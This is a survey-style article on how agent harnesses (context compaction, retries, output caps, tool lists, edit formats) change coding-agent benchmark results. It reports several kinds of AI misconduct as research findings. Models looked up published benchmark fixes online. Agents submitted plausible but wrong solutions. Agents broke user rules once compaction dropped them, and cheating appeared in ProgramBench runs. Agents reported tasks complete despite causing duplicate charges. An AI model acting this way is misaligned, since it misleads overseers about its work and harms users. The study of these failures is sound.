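The breakdown of failures is more useful to someone supervising an agent. OpenHands-SDK submitted 14 plausible but wrong solutions across the two models, while Goose and OpenCode submitted none. Goose mostly stopped when stuck, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Two harnesses with the same pass rate can therefore need different supervision, because a wrong solution that looks finished is harder to notice than a run that stops.

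### Why some large gaps are real

At least one gap is much larger than the difference between identical runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2, a model tuned for coding agents, ten times in each of two harnesses. It averaged 63.5% in a minimal harness called nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.5 points, so chance can't explain the gap of nearly 29 points. Training may be one cause. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues (2026) in which models fine-tuned on one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

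Liu and Han compared three mature products, connected each one properly to the benchmark and gave the models plenty of context. The gap can be much larger when one of these conditions is missing, as with OpenClaw's minimal adapter or the generalist harness that Kapoor and colleagues tried on code repair. The harness matters more when the context window is small. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe an experiment by Lewis (2026) in which better context handling with such a window raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

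The machines and services around an agent can also create gaps that look like harness effects. OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, and the download fails without internet access. When Liu and Han left the program out, OpenCode's score with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell by 11 points on the hard set and about 2 points on the large set. Chance could still produce the 11-point drop on 45 tasks.

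Time limits make the score also depend on speed. On Liu and Han's own servers, each step in Claude Code took about twice as long as in the other harnesses, so they allowed it more time. OpenCode had a much shorter limit with Qwen3.8-27B on the hard set, and 12 of its attempts over two runs timed out. When Liu and Han reran it with Claude Code's limit, no attempts timed out, but successes rose only from 31 to 32 out of 89.

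### Does a ranking of models survive a change of harness?

If every model gained equally from a better harness, the harness would affect scores but not rankings. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested whether they do, using five models and three harnesses on 139 general-assistant questions, with three attempts each. The first harness was ReAct, the plain loop that METR also used. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. The third had the model write a plan without tools and then carry it out from a fresh prompt. The effect of the harness differed significantly between models (*p* < 0.0001).

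The size of the effect is harder to establish. Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst harnesses were 14 points apart on the harder questions, but a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's service had interrupted many of its runs in the two planning harnesses. Excluding those runs widened the gap to 28 points, but it may also have left the planning harnesses with an easier mix of questions.

The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the planning harnesses had web search and a text editor. For Opus, the two planning harnesses had similar estimated advantages over ReAct, so the tools may account for much of the gap.

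Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measure how well rankings hold up across harnesses. They analysed data from 22 benchmarks, including the nine in Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard. For each of those nine, they estimated inter-scaffold reliability, which is close to 1 when two harnesses rank the models in the same order and close to 0 when the order in one says little about the order in the other. For *n* tasks, the formula is:

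ρ = (*V*ₘ + *V*ₜₘ/*n*) / (*V*ₘ + *V*ₜₘ/*n* + *V*ₘₕ + *V*ₑ/*n*)

*V*ₘ is the variance from lasting differences between models, and *V*ₜₘ is the variance from some models suiting some tasks better. *V*ₘₕ is the variance from some models suiting some harnesses better, and *V*ₑ is the remaining variation in individual outcomes. Adding tasks shrinks every term divided by *n* but not *V*ₘₕ, so more tasks won't stop a ranking from depending on the harness.

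The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. They are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

Hardy and colleagues find that a leaderboard's reliability depends heavily on what it is meant to rank. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete agents, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models alone. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the models' reliability by no more than about 0.10. The ranking is therefore much better evidence about the agents than about their models.

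They also estimate an 84% probability that harnesses differ more than models do in the tasks they suit. Liu and Han found nearly the opposite: swapping the model flipped twice as many outcomes as swapping the harness. The choice of harnesses may explain the disagreement. The leaderboard often pairs a generalist harness with one built for the benchmark, whereas Liu and Han's three harnesses all suit code repair.

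### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

Zheng and colleagues found larger differences between harnesses for the weaker of their two models. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also cite a study by Fan and colleagues (2026) in which a planning step improved accuracy for weaker models but mainly saved money for stronger ones. One explanation is that a strong model can make up for a poor harness, for example by working out how to edit files with only a shell.

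Ramp, a business-software company, tested models in their makers' own harnesses and in a generic one. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compares Ramp's results with a general index of model intelligence. The table shows the three largest and three smallest losses.

| Model | Intelligence index | Own harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
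| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Across the 13 models, those with a higher intelligence index tended to lose fewer points, but the trend just missed the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.051), and the index explained only 30% of the variation. micjm had also noticed the pattern in Ramp's chart before testing it on the same data, which makes the evidence weaker than the *p*-value suggests. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8. Ramp sells its own product, and micjm remarks that posts like this one help promote it.

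Starace predicted before collecting data that stronger models would depend less on the harness. With interrupted runs excluded, the results on the easier questions fit this prediction. The gap between harnesses was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model depended on the harness at least as much as the weakest.

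Task difficulty could explain why these findings differ. A model that already solves nearly every task has little room to improve, so it will score about the same in any competent harness. On harder tasks, the harness can affect the same model's score again. If this explanation is right, a team that upgrades its model and then gives it harder tasks should not expect the harness to stop mattering.

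### The limits of SWE-bench Verified

Much of the evidence for small harness effects comes from SWE-bench Verified, and the fixes for its tasks are public. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had internet access. DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. The DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded all these results and blocked internet access for the runs they report.

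An online comparison of harnesses may therefore partly measure how easily each one lets the model look up the answer. Blocking the network doesn't remove fixes the model may have memorised in training. Those fixes would help the model in every harness, and could make the harnesses look more alike than they would on a company's private code.

Some of the benchmark's tests are faulty or fragile. Liu and Han dropped eight tasks because the tests for those tasks depend on a public web service, and the tests for two other tasks timed out in most configurations.

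The benchmark is also close to its ceiling for the best models. With Claude Opus 5.5, all three harnesses passed the same 358 of the 391 shared tasks and failed the same 15, so their results differed on only 18. If the tests for some of those 15 reject correct patches, no harness could have improved its score on those tasks.

Liu and Han found similarly small differences on two other benchmarks, though they tested only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on these. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, no two harnesses differed by more than 2 points. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

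## How do context handling, retries and limits change what gets done?

Liu and Han found mostly small differences between harnesses that gave the model plenty of context. Larger differences can appear when a run reaches a limit. The harness's rules then determine what stays in the model's context, whether a half-finished response ends the run, and whether a stalled or failed attempt continues.

### When the context window fills

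When the context window is full, some harnesses end the run. Others drop the oldest messages, shorten old tool results, or replace the conversation with a summary (called compaction). *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) defines the trigger for compaction as ℓ(*H*) ≥ α*L*, where ℓ(*H*) is the length of the conversation in tokens, *L* is the model's limit and α is a fraction set in the harness, usually 90% to 95%.

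*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested two configurations of the Yuj harness with the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The context window was 20,480 tokens, and Claude Code's fixed instructions would fill about four fifths of it. The control configuration kept the whole conversation and stopped when the window was full, even if the patch was incomplete.

The other configuration began shortening old tool results once the prompt reached half the window. It left the newest four results whole and kept only the beginning and end of older ones. The length limit for an older result halved as its age doubled. In one Django task, the configuration cut a 26,684-character result to 512 characters. It also responded to stalls, for example by telling the model that it had repeated a failing command, and it corrected or blocked a few predictable command errors.

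The control solved 43 tasks and the changed configuration solved 72, a gain of 17 percentage points. Each configuration ran only once per task, but 34 tasks passed only with the changes and 5 passed only without them, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The same settings also raised the number of tasks solved by three other open-weight models. With Qwen3.6, the advantage shrank as the context window grew.

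| Window in tokens | Solved by the control, of 169 | Solved with shortening and stall handling |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

Lewis ran the three window sizes at different times, so changes in the software may explain some of the difference between rows. Within each row, the two configurations differed only in the package of changes.

Lewis did not test the parts of the package separately. Judging by the logs, shortening seems to have produced most of the effect at 20,480 tokens, because it was active in 140 of the 169 runs, while the stall detector found a problem in only 31. The changes also let the agent work longer. It took about twice as many turns as the control, which had often stopped by then, and used about a quarter more prompt tokens per solved task. The experiment doesn't show whether shortening works better than compaction,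 because the control used neither.

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared replacing old tool outputs with a placeholder to using model-written summaries, testing SWE-agent with five model configurations. Placeholders halved the cost compared with the unmodified agent, and the agent solved about as many tasks with them as with summaries.

### What summaries leave out

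*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) varied compaction inside OpenCode on tasks that take hours. The agents replicated research papers (PaperBench), rebuilt a program from its observed behaviour (ProgramBench) or trained a small language model (PostTrainBench). Compaction thresholds ranged from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run.

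The threshold made no clear difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

The summarising method also affected some models and not others. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while the change in Opus 4.6's score was within the margin of error. These figures are rough because they come from three papers with two runs each, but a team still has reason to retest a new summarising method on its own model.

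Salle and colleagues think most scores held up because the agent's progress was on disk, so it could reread its own files after a compaction. A rule that the user stated once in the conversation has no copy on disk. ProgramBench's opening message contains three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three and the tenth omitted about two, although the harness explicitly prompted the model to include constraints. Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

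Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 269 user instructions taken from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

In the ProgramBench runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so rules lost in compaction can't explain how it started. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives more direct evidence about the effect of losing rules, from 1,323 episodes with seven models. Agents never broke the rules while they could see them, but broke them in 30% of episodes after compaction. They broke the rule in 38% of episodes where the summary had dropped it and in none where the summary had kept it. Keeping the rules in the context through each compaction took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%, though Chen also reports cases where this fails.

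A change to compaction can therefore raise the harm rate without changing the pass rate. A team that judges the change only by completed tasks would miss the increase.

### GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% and 99.9%

In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, the agent receives no instructions and has to learn each game's rules and goal by playing. The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline. If the harness discards what the model has worked out, the model may have to work it out again.

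OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how context handling affected GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored only 7.8%. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only a record of moves with brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports that both changes helped but gives no separate score for each.

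In September 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The table shows the scores on the semi-private games and the total costs, to the nearest thousand dollars, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

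| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

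The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When the harnesses are compared at the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at max effort to about 80 at low effort. The Provider Adapter cost less at every setting.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a common, provider-neutral interface for comparing models. It also argues that an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness. OpenAI recommends evaluations that retain reasoning and use compaction, because it trains its models that way and uses the same setup in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument is sound for a buyer who will run the model with those settings.

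A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% on one harness against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the other, the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so the improvement on the same harness was 55 points rather than 92. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had also published the mixed comparison. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two harnesses.

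### When a response hits the output cap

Harnesses also limit the length of a single response, and the model's reasoning often counts towards that limit. If a response reaches the limit before the tool call is complete, the harness has nothing to execute. It can then end the run, as OpenCode did with Qwen3.8-27B, or prompt the model to continue.

*ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how a cap on response length can look like a weakness in the model. The benchmark capped responses at 1,024 tokens and ended any run that hit the cap. This limit is ample for a tool call, since 99% of responses in successful runs were under about 480 tokens, but it is tight for models that reason at length first. When the harness showed the model 128 tools instead of 8, the share of runs that hit the cap rose from 1.6% to 13.6%.

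In the six configurations that hit the cap most often, the longer tool list lowered success by 43.7 points, but by only 2.7 points when the cap was 16 times as high. Many of the original runs had ended before the model chose a tool, so their failures could have been mistaken for an inability to choose among many tools.

Across the benchmark, 91.5% of failures ended at a harness limit and only 5.5% with a wrong conclusion. The harness allowed only two more calls than the task required, and it stopped a run as soon as the agent had made too many calls to finish within that allowance. Looser limits might not have prevented most of the failures, because a model that wasted calls through its own mistakes would also have ended at a limit.

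Even a very high token cap can affect the score. In *GVS5H* (2026), a test of models on coding problems, raising the cap for Qwen3.8-27B from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens increased its score by 3.2 points, to 70.0%. Recording why each run ended would let a team separate cut-off responses from wrong answers.

### When a run stalls

A model can also stop before it reaches any limit, for example by sending a message without a tool call. GPT-5 did this in METR's Codex runs when it offered further help to a user who wasn't there. The harness can then end the run or reply with an instruction to continue.

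In *PaperBench* (2025), OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini improved significantly when the harness removed their option to finish early and prompted them to work in small steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had beaten o1 in the ordinary harness, scored below it in the new one. The paper attributes this to the prompts suiting OpenAI's models better. All three models are old now, but the result shows that a rule meant to keep agents working can reverse a ranking.

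Lewis's stall detector uses fixed rules to look for repeated work, such as running the same command and getting the same error, or reading repeatedly without making an edit. When it finds a match, it issues a reminder. This can break a loop, but Lewis notes that it may also interrupt useful repetition.

### A worked retry example

Many harnesses check an agent's answer and have the agent try again if the answer fails. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, the checker accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones, and the harness allows three independent tries.

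Each try has a 70% chance of producing a right answer that the checker accepts, and a 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% chance of producing a wrong answer that it accepts. The checker rejects the remaining 24% of tries, and the harness starts again. The second try therefore happens on 24% of tasks and the third on 0.24² = 5.76%.

| | Right | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First try | 70.0% | 6.0% | 24.0% |
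| Second try | 16.8% | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| Third try | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Final outcome | 90.8% | 7.8% | 1.4% unfinished |

Allowing the same model three tries instead of one raises the share of correct results by almost 21 percentage points. It also raises the share of wrong results that reach the user from 6.0% to 7.8%. The average task takes about 1.3 tries, so the cost rises by roughly 30% if all tries cost the same.

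Further tries would add little. About 92% of accepted answers (0.70/0.76) are right however many tries the harness allows, so only a better agent or a stricter checker could raise that share.

The gain also depends on the tries being independent. Suppose instead that the agent always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest. Retries then add no right answers, but each retry gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong one. After three tries, 70% of tasks have right answers, 0.30 × (1 − 0.8³) ≈ 14.6% have wrong answers that were accepted, and 15.4% are unfinished. Both agents have a 70% pass rate on a single attempt, so a team can't tell from that figure alone whether retries will help.

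### Retries that repeat real actions

Retrying is harmless for a calculation but not for an action such as charging a customer. If every try in the example charged a card before the checker ran, 24% of customers would be charged more than once. Most of those runs would still end with a right answer and be recorded as successes.

When a tool call such as a payment request times out, the agent can't tell whether the service never received the request or made the charge but its reply was lost. If the agent retries, it may charge the customer twice, and if it doesn't, the payment may never be made.

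*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested such failures in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. A ledger recorded every action that took effect, including duplicate charges that the agent later refunded. When a service had acted but the reply was lost, frontier models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying.

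Checking doesn't help if the first request is still in progress. The agent finds no charge, sends another request, and both go through. Frontier models caused duplicates in 56% of these runs. Li proves that no policy based only on checking can avoid this unless the longest possible delay is known. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a harness that waited at least 120 seconds before checking succeeded 99% of the time.

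A more general remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with a request. The service carries out at most one request per key, so a retry with the same key has no further effect. When every service in Li's sandbox accepted keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key on the first request or changed it on the retry.

The way a prompt describes a second key can affect whether a model reuses the valid one. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second key was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time.

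Li found little difference between whole harnesses, with duplicate rates between 26% and 30% for three production harnesses and a minimal one. A single retry setting made a much larger difference. Li added software that, like many standard client programs, repeated failed calls up to three times before the model saw any error. The table shows averages over four models, with success rates for the runs in which Li injected a fault.

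| | Without automatic retries | With automatic retries |
|---|---|---|
| Task complete at the end | About 100% | About 100% |
| Complete, with every action done exactly once | 72% | 50% |
| Tool calls per run | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Tokens per run | 15,500 | 10,800 |

A team that logged only final outcomes and cost would see this change as an improvement, because the success rate stayed the same and token use fell by about 30%. The agent's own reports would rarely reveal the duplicates. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had produced a duplicate. To find the duplicates, the team would have to log every attempt, including those the harness makes without showing them to the model, and compare them with the records of the service that carried out the action.

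## How do the number, description and call format of tools change success?

The harness sends the model each tool's name, description and accepted parameters as text, and the model has to reply with a call in the right format. A developer can offer more tools, reword their descriptions or require a different format without changing the model. Adding a tool can also let the agent do something it couldn't do before, and records of its earlier operation contain no evidence of how it would use that ability.

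Many tools come from outside the harness through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A service such as GitHub runs an MCP server, which publishes a list of operations with their descriptions. Any harness that supports the protocol can show this list to the model and pass the model's calls to the server, so its developers don't need separate code for each service. The service's operator can also change the list, which changes the model's tools without any change to the harness.

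### More tools than the task needs

Tool descriptions take up context. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens before the user had asked for anything. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more than 300 tools, whose descriptions filled about 30,000 tokens. The harness sent these descriptions again at every step, so a task with eleven rounds of tool calls included them twelve times, using about 360,000 tokens in total. Long descriptions also force a harness with a small context window to shorten the conversation sooner.

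A longer tool list also gives the model more ways to choose wrongly. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes several kinds of wrong tool that a model is likely to pick. One does a related job, such as `create_event` when the task is to change an existing event. Another is the right tool used too early, such as `update_event` before the agent knows which event to update. A third is nearly the same as the right tool, such as `search_emails` when the task needs `search_email_ids`.

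Similar tools can cause mistakes even when the list is short. In *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026), models had to pick the one correct tool, usually from a list of six. Some models made almost no mistakes when the other tools were clearly different, but began to fail when the list included near-synonyms of the correct tool.

One remedy is to search the full set of tools and show the model only a shortlist. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) compares a fixed shortlist of five tools with one whose length varies by request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time with the variable lists, which tended to be shorter, and 87.1% with the fixed ones. When the right tool was on the list but not at the top, it picked correctly 76.8% of the time with the variable lists and 60.9% with the fixed ones.

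A shortlist can also leave out the tool that the task needs, which makes a correct choice impossible. In a test with 3,251 tools, the fixed list included the right tool for 64.7% of requests and the variable list for 61.9%. Replacing a full list with a shortlist may therefore reduce wrong choices but add this kind of failure, so a team should count the two separately.

Giving a model even one unnecessary tool can stop it from answering. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested models on the same questions with and without a related tool that they did not need. With the tool available, models failed to give 1,056 answers that they had given without it. A model could correctly avoid calling the tool and still decline to answer. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the system prompt raised the answer rate by up to 45.6 points, but models then sometimes failed to use the tool when they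 needed it.

A longer tool list can lower success for reasons other than poor tool selection. In ToolBottleneckBench, most of the drop between 8 and 128 tools disappeared when the harness allowed longer responses. In ComplexMCP, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55.31% of the tasks, while people using the same tools completed 93.61%. That gap doesn't measure the effect of tool count, because the tasks also involved simulated service failures and tools that depended on one another.

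### Reworded and revised tools

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied how often MCP tools change, using 9,273 versions of 515 published servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The number of tools and parameters and the length of the descriptions tended to grow.

They then had a language model make realistic revisions to 123 servers and tested 12 models on 201 tasks with the original and revised tools. In one task, the agent has to find morning train tickets from Beijing to Shanghai and add them to a travel plan. The task is the same with both sets of tools, but the revised ticket tool has a new minimum-price parameter, and its description now explains where to look up station codes.

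Task fulfilment fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 after the tools were revised. Added and modified tools caused most of the drop, while removing redundant tools or parameters made almost no difference. But the revisions often changed what the tools did as well as their descriptions. The tasks may also have favoured the original tools, because they were written and checked with those versions. The drop is therefore not an estimate of the effect of wording, but it is a good reason to retest an agent after a server update.

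Evidence on the effect of wording alone is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled changes well when only formats and parameter names differed. But in RetryBench, changing the second key's label made GPT-5.6 Luna much less likely to choose the valid key.

These results are compatible. The harness sends the current tool definitions with every request, so the model can normally use a parameter's new name as easily as the old one. A rename should cause trouble mainly when the system prompt or saved notes still contain the old name, or when the model got used to it in training. The new label in RetryBench, however, made the wrong choice look more suitable. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) similarly notes that if a tool's description is too general, the model may choose that tool over the one it needs.

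Developers also use descriptions to steer the agent. *AgentX* (2025) added a hint to a web-page tool that the model should use it after a search when it needs more detail. This can alter the order of an agent's actions without changing the tool's code.

### Shell commands, dedicated tools and code

The idea that an agent needs its own kind of interface goes back to *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which argued that language models are a new kind of software user. It introduced commands designed for models to view files, edit code and run tests. Agents built on the models of the time scored 10.7 points higher on SWE-bench with this interface than with a plain shell.

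Newer models seem to need dedicated tools less. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified in the shell-only mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% in SWE-agent, which has dedicated tools. It lists the newer Gemini 3 Pro at 74.2% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.2% in the vendor's harness. These figures come from different testers and compare whole harnesses, not just tools, so they only suggest a trend. Liu and Han's controlled comparison also suggests it, since Claude Code, which has dedicated file tools, scored almost the same on average as mini-SWE-agent.

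*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of tools within a single harness. One had a shell plus dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing files and fetching web pages. The other had only the shell for this work. The study tested three sizes of Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

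| Model | Benchmark | Pass rate, all tools | Pass rate, shell only | Cost per task, all tools | Cost per task, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | SWE-bench | 25.2% | 10.2% | $0.09 | $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | SWE-bench | 44.0% | 42.4% | $0.34 | $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | SWE-bench | 65.8% | 69.4% | $2.33 | $1.11 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | SWE-bench | 68.6% | 45.4% | $3.14 | $1.72 |
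| Nemotron-3 30B | Terminal-Bench | 13.5% | 3.4% | $0.14 | $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | Terminal-Bench | 28.1% | 23.6% | $0.28 | $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | Terminal-Bench | 44.9% | 50.6% | $2.43 | $1.70 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | Terminal-Bench | 37.1% | 43.8% | $2.22 | $2.75 |

The smallest model often called tools that had been removed, and 66% of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended this way. The largest model combined several steps into one command, which cut its cost on SWE-bench by about half. Its 3.6-point gain there was statistically significant, but each version ran only once per task. Identical runs can also differ by that much, so the comparison needs to be rerun.

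Mistral's results show that a general measure of model strength is not enough to predict how removing tools will affect a model. With all tools available, Mistral scored higher than the largest Nemotron model on SWE-bench, yet it lost 23 points without the dedicated tools. With only the shell, 32.8% of its runs ended without an edit to any file, compared with 1.2% with all tools. On Terminal-Bench, where it already did most of its work through the shell, removing the other tools did no detectable harm.

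Yang, Yu and Desell (*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, 2026) tested a third option, a single tool that runs Python or shell code in a session that persists between calls. They used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 93 computation tasks and 100 code-repair tasks, with three runs per task. The table compares the single tool with the cheaper of two alternatives, the agent's default tools or a shell without editing tools.

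| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate, in points | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 | −6.7% |
| Code repair | Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4% |
| Code repair | Codex | +0.3 | −19.9% |

No change in pass rate was statistically significant, and of the changes in cost, only the two largest savings were. Each set had about 100 tasks, so a real difference of a few points in pass rate could have gone undetected.

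Codex's savings on code repair came from combining several file lookups into one script and printing only the parts it needed. Claude Code had to write a script for each edit, which increased its output by 40%. Most of its extra cost came from tasks that at least one version failed. On tasks that every version usually passed, it cost only 4.1% more.

Yang and colleagues explain these results with the idea of a tool-use tax. A dedicated tool is worthwhile only if the ability it adds outweighs the burden of including its description. A file-reading tool adds little for a model that can read the same file with a shell command. Changes to tools are therefore likely to matter least when the model has an alternative that it uses well and that can do the same work. Even a strong model can fail if a shortlist of tools leaves out the only suitable one.

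### MCP or the command line

Many services offer both an MCP server and a command-line program. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on one GitHub task, using seven harnesses and five models. The agent had to find an issue, create a branch, apply a patch, commit it, open a pull request and report the number of files in a directory. The testers checked the repository and the reported count rather than relying on the agent's claim of success.

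Five harnesses supported both MCP and the command line. They completed 16 of 19 runs with each interface, and 25 of 29 with each in a set of repeat runs. Results still differed by interface for at least one combination of harness and model. Qwen Code with the model GLM-5.2 failed all four attempts with MCP but completed the task from the command line.

Neither MCP nor the command line consistently used fewer input tokens. In 13 pairs where the same harness and model completed the task both ways, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. Nine of the 13 ratios were between 0.61 and 1.30, too close to 1 to distinguish from the variation between identical runs. Token use in identical runs typically differed by a factor of 1.5, and in one configuration by a factor of 5.4.

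The harness made a larger difference. Pi and Tau, two small harnesses without MCP support, used about 15,000 and 16,000 input tokens in a typical successful run. The other five used between 82,000 and 411,000, even without an MCP server attached.

Sending tool descriptions only on request may reduce the number of tokens used with MCP. Hermes sent seven descriptions at each step and fetched the others when the model requested them, while the other four harnesses sent GitHub's full list of 44. Hermes used about a third as many tokens with MCP as those four. But its token use was already among the lowest of the five without MCP, so sending fewer descriptions can't explain the whole difference.

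Agents also don't always use the tools they are offered. In an earlier trial, Alier Forment and colleagues attached the MCP server in 21 runs. Only six used MCP alone, and another six did all the work through the shell. Telling the model which interface to use made little difference. Separating the credentials so that the shell couldn't log in to GitHub worked better. A before-and-after test of a new tool should therefore log the calls the agent makes.

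A faulty connection can make a tool look weak. In one configuration, the MCP server received the name of the variable that held its password instead of the password, so GitHub rejected every call. The run looked like an ordinary partial success, and only the agent's closing message revealed the cause. Failed runs made up more than 40% of spending on MCP before the testers fixed the fault and 12.9% afterwards.

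### File-edit formats

An agent that changes code also has to write each edit in a format the harness can apply. In a unified diff, the model gives line numbers along with the old and new lines. In search-and-replace, it copies the existing text to be changed and gives its replacement. It can also rewrite the whole file, which avoids having to locate the edit but takes more output.

Line numbers are a common source of failure. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that edit formats that rely on them were far less accurate than rewriting all the code, even when the model could see the line numbers. This helps explain why so many of OpenClaw's text patches failed with the minimal adapter.

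Search-and-replace edits can fail when the search text matches more than one place in the document. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) converted known correct edits into this format and then applied them, so the model's skill played no part. Between 81% and 94% of edits gave the right result, depending on the dataset, and every failure came from text that matched more than once. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) reports that larger models are better at choosing distinctive text to search for.

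Some harnesses choose the edit format to suit the model. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), the coding agent Aider has 13 formats, and OpenCode chooses between two. Other harnesses try to repair inexact edits. The one in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries up to nine ways of matching the search text, for example by ignoring indentation. This can let an edit succeed despite a small copying error, but a loose match could also change the wrong passage. A team that changes the matching rules should check for misplaced edits as well as rejected ones.

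### New presentation or new power

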